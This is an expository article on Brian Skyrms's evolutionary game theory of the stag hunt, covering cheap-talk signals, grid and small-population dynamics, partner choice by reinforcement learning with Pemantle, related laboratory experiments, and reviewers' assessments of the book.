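Suppose, at the standard payoffs, that 30 percent of the population are Nationalists who send A, 5 percent are Hare Hunters who send A, and 65 percent are Hare Hunters who send B. About 86 percent of those who send A are then Nationalists, and none of those who send B are. The Nationalists earn 4 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.65 = 3.15 and the Hare Hunters earn 3, so the Nationalists spread, although 30 percent would be far too few for stag hunting to spread without signals. In the end everyone sends A and hunts stag, and a player learns nothing from seeing an A. Someone who studied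 only that final state would find no sign that the signals had mattered. Skyrms took this as an important difference between evolutionary game theory and the theory of rational choice, since an analysis of equilibria alone leaves out how a population reaches them.

Signals can also work this way when they cost something. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes a model in which signals and responses evolve together. In the model, cooperation is nearly complete in the stag hunt but only partial in the prisoner's dilemma. The proposed explanation is that signals temporarily coordinate who receives cooperation. This differs from Zahavi's explanation, in which the cost guarantees honesty.

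### Signals among neighbours and in larger groups

Zollman put the eight strategies on Skyrms's grid and kept the rule of copying the most successful neighbour. When populations started from random mixtures and a hare was worth half a share of the stag, on average more than 99.9 percent of players ended up hunting stag. With payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, to which Aumann's argument applies, the figure was still 99.5 percent, although the populations that settled took about three times as long to do so. Signals had little room to improve the outcome, because stag hunting had nearly always taken over in Skyrms's runs without them.

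Signals make much more difference when everyone hunts hare. At the standard payoffs, a lone Nationalist with an unused signal earns 24 from his eight neighbours, the same as each of them earns, so he can survive until a neighbour happens to adopt the same strategy. Each of the two then earns 4 + 7 × 3 = 25. The surrounding players copy them, and the patch grows by one rank every round. Without signals, stag hunting needed at least eight simultaneous errors to gain a lasting foothold.

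This works less well if the hare hunters already use both signals. A block of nine cooperators can form where all the neighbours send the same signal. But at the standard payoffs it stays that size, as it does without signals, unless players can also copy people two steps away. The grid also undermines the mixed equilibrium of Individualists. With an average of one mutation per generation, every population of Individualists that Zollman simulated switched entirely to stag hunting, after an average of 107 generations.

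In a small population that meets at random, a handshake can spread by chance while it is still rare. Suppose twenty hunters reproduce and replace one another one at a time. A lone Nationalist with a signal the natives don't use does as well as they do, and his descendants do better once there are two of them, so his line has at least a one-in-twenty chance of taking over. Without signals, twenty hunters who chose best responses needed sixteen simultaneous errors to switch to stag.

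A new signal has a harder start in larger groups. In *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (2015), Pacheco, Skyrms and their co-authors modelled finite populations whose members act on the most common signal in their group and toss a coin to break ties. If newcomers with an unused signal make up 1 percent of a large population that forms groups of five at random, a newcomer will find that signal in the majority only about six times in 10,000. In pairs, a newcomer would meet another newcomer one time in 100.

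### Talk in the laboratory

Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's argument on 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and chose between actions labelled Red and Blue. In one version of the game the safe action paid the same whatever the partner did, and in the other it paid more if the partner took the risky action. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", knowing they did not have to keep to it. In the table, stag is the risky action and hare is the safe one.

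| | Hare pays a fixed amount | Hare pays more if the partner hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hunt stag, no messages** | 2% | 5.5% |
| **Both hunt stag, with messages** | 70% | 18.5% |
| **One hunts stag alone, no messages** | 30% | 27% |
| **One hunts stag alone, with messages** | 13.5% | 47% |
| **Players who announce stag and then hunt it** | 87% | 45% |

People announced stag about equally often in both versions, but they acted differently afterward. When both players had announced stag, more than 96 percent of choices were stag in the first version and fewer than half in the second. Aumann was right that the payoffs affect how far people can trust a promise. But talk had some effect where his argument implies it should have none, and part of that effect was harmful, because more people ended up hunting stag alone.

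Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found far more cooperation in a game of Aumann's type. Only one player sent a message, and he chose it before his action, the order Farrell had in mind. After a message favouring stag, players hunted stag 94 percent of the time. The smaller number of speakers can't explain the difference by itself, because in an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, using a game with a fixed payoff for the safe action, talk worked better when both players spoke. The procedure seems to matter as well as the payoffs.

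Players can also judge a partner by what he has done before. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with observation of the partner's previous action in the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken. Messages helped more than observation when the structure of the game made them credible, and less when it did not.

Most of this evidence bears on Aumann's argument more directly than on Skyrms's model, because the subjects already shared a language. The same is true of *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), in which four AI language models each broadcast one word before a stag hunt that succeeds only if all four join in. Its hare hunters always earn 3, so they gain nothing by misleading the others. An experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues (1998), which Zollman describes, is closer to Skyrms's starting point. Small groups of people who received signals with no prior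 meaning agreed on how to use them in fewer than twenty plays. But they were playing a sender-receiver game, so the experiment did not test whether new signals can also get people to risk hunting stag.

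## Choosing partners, and how reviewers judged the book

On the circle and the grid, players can change what they do but not whom they meet. In life, someone who keeps failing with the same partners can also look for new ones. The last part of Skyrms's book builds on a model of this that he developed with the mathematician Robin Pemantle. In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, Skyrms and Pemantle (2000) describe the interaction structure as the probabilities that players visit one another. Players adjust these probabilities by reinforcement learning, in which a choice becomes more likely in proportion to the payoffs it has brought.

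### Learning whom to visit

Every morning, each member of a small group visits one other member. Player *i* gives every other player *j* a weight *w*<sub>ij</sub>, which starts at 1, and

probability that *i* visits *j* = *w*<sub>ij</sub> / (sum of all *i*'s weights).

The host always accepts and can receive any number of visitors in a day. Visitor and host then play the stag hunt, and each adds his own payoff to the weight he gives the other. The payoffs are 1, 0 and 0.75, the standard ones divided by four.

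Skyrms and Pemantle began with a simpler case in which every visit is equally pleasant. Even then, random pairing does not last, because a chance visit early on makes another visit to the same person more likely. If only visitors learn, each player's choices are like draws from an urn in which you return each ball you draw and add another of the same colour. The proportions eventually settle, but the probability that they settle at exactly equal shares is zero. Skyrms and Pemantle concluded in *Learning to Network* (2004) that uniform random encounters, the usual assumption in evolutionary game theory, are a very artificial state.

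Suppose A and B hunt stag while C and D hunt hare. On the first day, A visits B, B visits C, C visits A, and D visits C. A and B each add 1 to the weight they give the other. They add nothing for their meetings with C, who adds 0.75 to the weight he gives each person he met. On the second day, A and B visit each other, C visits B, and D visits C again. A and B now give each other a weight of 4 and still give each hare hunter a weight of 1. The table shows each hunter's chance of choosing the other hunter of his type on his next visit.

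| | At the start | After day 1 | After day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (stag)** | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| **B (stag)** | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| **C (hare)** | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| **D (hare)** | 33% | 47% | 56% |

A stag hunter's weight for a hare hunter never rises above 1, while his weights for other stag hunters grow without limit. His chance of visiting a hare hunter therefore approaches zero.

Hare hunters earn 0.75 from any visit, so the visits they make give them no reason to prefer one another. They learn that preference from the visits they receive. Once stag hunters stop visiting them, only other hare hunters do, and each such visit adds to the weight the host gives them. Skyrms and Pemantle proved that in the long run both types visit only their own kind. Hare hunters take much longer to get there. On a rough calculation, a stag hunter's chance of visiting the other type eventually halves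 each time the number of days doubles, while a hare hunter's halves only when the number of days quadruples.

Learning thus produces the correlation that stag hunting needs, without anyone knowing who hunts what. The model makes this somewhat too easy, because a stag hunter loses nothing when a hare hunter visits him and always has time for his other meetings. Skyrms and Pemantle acknowledged that in reality such a visit would waste his time.

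### When hunters can also change strategy

So far, no hunter in the model has changed strategy. Skyrms and Pemantle next gave each hunter some chance each day of switching to the strategy that had been more successful in the group the day before. They ran this version for 1,000 days at a time.

| Daily chance of revising | Initial weights | Runs in which all ended up hunting stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 22% |
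| 0.01 | 1 | 71% |
| 0.1 or 0.01 | 1,000 | Under 1% |

All the other runs that started with weights of 1 ended with everyone hunting hare. The difference between 22 and 71 percent depends on how quickly hunters learn whom to visit compared with how often they revise what they hunt. Take five stag hunters and five hare hunters. At first a stag hunter has four chances in nine of visiting another stag hunter, so a visit earns him 0.44 on average, while a hare hunter earns 0.75. Their average payoffs are equal when that chance reaches three quarters. If the weights grow at their expected rate, this takes about nine days, and until then people who revise will mostly switch to hare. With a revision chance of 0.1, about six of the ten hunters will have had an opportunity to revise by then. With a chance of 0.01, the expected number is less than one, so the stag hunters usually have time to find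 each other. After that they earn more, and the hare hunters gradually copy them.

Initial weights of 1,000 slow the search for partners, because adding 1 to a weight of 1,000 hardly changes it. The same calculation now gives nearly 9,000 days instead of nine. When the run ends after 1,000 days, a stag hunter's chance of visiting another stag hunter has risen only from 44 to about 50 percent. The hunters have been meeting almost at random throughout, and hare hunting takes over as it does in the replicator dynamics.

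Group size matters for the same reason. Two stag hunters among ten people need about 24 days to reach the three-quarters mark, which is encouraging because the replicator dynamics requires far more than two. Two among a thousand would need more than 5,000 days, and would have to keep hunting stag all that time while everyone around them did better.

Under imitation, the remaining hare hunters switch to stag because they compare their payoffs with those of the whole group. If they instead choose the best response to the people they last met, they keep hunting hare once the types have separated, because all those people hunted hare. Stag hunters likewise keep hunting stag. The group stays divided, with stag hunters earning 4 from each hunt at the standard payoffs and hare hunters earning 3. On Ellison's circle, stag hunting died out under best response because stag hunters could not leave their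 hare-hunting neighbours. Here they can leave, so both strategies persist. Skyrms and Pemantle remarked that a group may also end up with both strategies in use at intermediate speeds.

Skyrms and Pemantle also tried a version in which hunters learn by reinforcement both whom to visit and what to hunt. Each of the ten hunters had an additional pair of weights, one for stag and one for hare. Two hunters started out strongly inclined to stag, with weights of 100 to 1, two were just as strongly inclined to hare, and six were undecided. Over 10,000 runs at each setting, stag hunting again did better when hunters changed partners easily and habits slowly, and hare hunting did better in the opposite case.

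A conventional analysis of equilibria would miss all of this, because who visits whom appears to make no difference. If a move in the ten-person game consists of choosing a partner and an action, then everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium whatever the pattern of visits, and so is everyone hunting hare.

### Fading memory

In the basic model, a payoff from years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Skyrms and Pemantle also modeled forgetting by multiplying all the old weights by a number below 1 each day before adding the new payoffs. Forgetting helps stag hunters find each other, because their useless weights for hare hunters now shrink. But a hare hunter who happens to visit the same stag hunter several times in a row may forget everyone else and visit only him from then on.

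In *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms measured both effects in a three-person stag hunt with six stag hunters and six hare hunters. When hunters lost half of their accumulated weights each day, a stag hunter's chance of visiting a hare hunter fell below half a percent within 50 days in all 1,000 trials. But in 384 of them, at least one hare hunter was still meeting a stag hunter after 10,000 days. This happened in 6 trials when the daily loss was a fifth, and in none when it was a tenth.

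Forgetting also breaks a group into cliques. In the simplest three-person version, where every meeting pays everyone the same, Pemantle and Skyrms proved that any group of six or more will eventually split into closed circles of three, four or five people, however slow the forgetting. The word "eventually" matters a great deal here. They ran groups of six for a million rounds:

| Weight lost each round | Groups that split, out of 1,000 |
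|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 40% | 994 |
| 30% | 13 |
| 20% | 0 |

The theorem holds for the last row too, but as forgetting slows, the waiting time grows at least as fast as exp(*c*/*x*), where *x* is the fraction lost each round and *c* is some positive constant. Pemantle and Skyrms report that the best overall fit to data from laboratory games puts *x* below 0.01, although some individuals forget at a rate near 0.5. Most groups would not last long enough to reach the limit, so the model's implications for real people come from the middle of the process. This helps the comparison with a social contract, because a society split into circles of at most five could hardly cooperate as a whole.

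### Chosen partners in the laboratory

In *Experiments with Network Formation*, Corbae and Duffy (2007) let people choose their partners in a stag hunt. They divided 96 students into groups of four. In each game, the students first proposed links, and a link formed only if both sides had proposed it. They then played five rounds, choosing one action to use against all their partners. Two stag hunters got 60 cents each, a lone stag hunter got nothing, and hare paid 35 cents. A player with several partners received the average.

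After the links had formed, the computer picked one player at random in each group and made him hunt hare in all five rounds. The others did not know who it was. If the group has split into two pairs, only the hare hunter's partner suffers. He tries stag once, gets nothing, and hunts hare from then on, while the other pair hunts stag throughout. If everyone has linked to everyone, the three free players can still earn 40 cents a round from stag, but each of them has the hare hunter as a partner. Before the draw, a player can expect to earn about $2.29 from a game in pairs and $1.94 if everyone has linked to everyone.

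Corbae and Duffy imposed a network in the first game and let the students choose their partners afterward. All eight groups that started in pairs were in pairs again in their last game. No group rebuilt the network that linked everyone to everyone, and rings of four made up only 1 percent of the chosen networks. Pairs made up 28 percent, compared with the 5 percent expected from random proposals. Groups that started in the larger networks had trouble forming pairs because four people had to make matching proposals without talking. They ended up with two pairs, or one pair and two people alone, between a quarter and a third of the time. On average, players with at least one partner earned 85 to 95 percent of what they would have earned in the best equilibrium for their network.

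The students used the choice of links to protect cooperation, as Skyrms would expect. But they could not learn who hunts hare and avoid him, as his stag hunters do, because the computer chose the forced hare hunter afresh after the links had formed. They learned only how many partners to have. Cooperation was also less of a problem to begin with, since subjects nearly always coordinated on stag, whatever the network, when Corbae and Duffy left out the forced hare hunter.

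### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers received the book warmly. Robert van Rooij praised it in the logic journal *Studia Logica*, and the publisher's page quotes the *Times Literary Supplement* as calling it "dense but exciting". J. McKenzie Alexander, who had worked with Skyrms on the model of bargaining with neighbours, wrote the most searching review, in *Economics and Philosophy* (2006). He thought the book surpassed Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), and he agreed with Skyrms that the stag hunt is a better model of the social contract than the prisoner's dilemma. He thought the chapter on the evolution of inference was the least developed because it only sketches a model.

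Alexander also credited the book with answering an old complaint. In 1996 Skyrms had put correlation into the replicator dynamics as a number he could set as he liked, and critics asked what stopped him from invoking it whenever it was convenient. The chapters on neighbours and on choosing partners explain where correlation could come from. Alexander doubted, however, that the two explanations fit together, because the grids in the first part are regular and fixed, while the networks that form in the last part are irregular and probabilistic. This is a fair criticism of the book as a single account, but it matters less for the result about partners, because hunters who find each other by visiting don't need a grid.

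Alexander's larger worry was about the kind of explanation the book offers. Skyrms shows that location, signals, partners and the relative speed of learning each make a difference. Alexander argued that if so many things matter, they may all have to be just right to produce the society we have, and we already knew that at least one path led here. The figures above support his argument to some extent, since the same ten hunters may be likely or very unlikely to end up cooperating, depending on how quickly they change their habits.

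Reviewers had raised similar objections to Skyrms's 1996 book, which dealt with different games and made a stronger claim. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, pointed out that a concept of justice would include resentment of those who take more than an equal share, and that explaining why people divide things equally does not explain this resentment. He also doubted that our ancestors often bargained as equals, since the stronger animal could usually take what it wanted, and he thought alliances mattered more. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, wanted much more evidence connecting the models to actual human evolution, though they did not object to idealization.

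Kitcher's first objection has less force against the later book, because Skyrms now asks only how people could get from one pattern of behaviour to another. The demand for evidence still applies in full, as does a remark by Barrett and colleagues that people choose partners for their own advantage, so a greedy bargainer will look for a modest one. At the standard payoffs, hare hunters gain nothing from visiting stag hunters, but defectors in the prisoner's dilemma do gain from visiting cooperators, and under the visiting rule they would learn to keep doing so. Free choice of partners is therefore a less general remedy than the stag hunt makes it look.

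On the charge of unreality, Pemantle and Skyrms wrote that they did not pretend to give a realistic account of how small groups hunt. They defended the exercise by arguing that experiments on animals and people support its learning rule, that simple models can become parts of more complex ones, and that their mathematical results hold for a wide class of models. Paternotte (2015) added a philosophical defence in *Social Dynamics*, a review of a later collection that reprints the network papers. Paternotte argued that a simulation can offer a possible explanation, which is enough to refute a claim that something could not have happened. The explanation can be simple if the result survives changes in the assumptions, and if it does not, the model helps to identify which details matter.

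That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a group of mostly hare hunters must stay that way, but it shows only that such a change could have happened. To show that it probably did, someone would have to find out how quickly people in early societies changed companions compared with how quickly they changed their way of making a living, and the network papers contain no such measurement.
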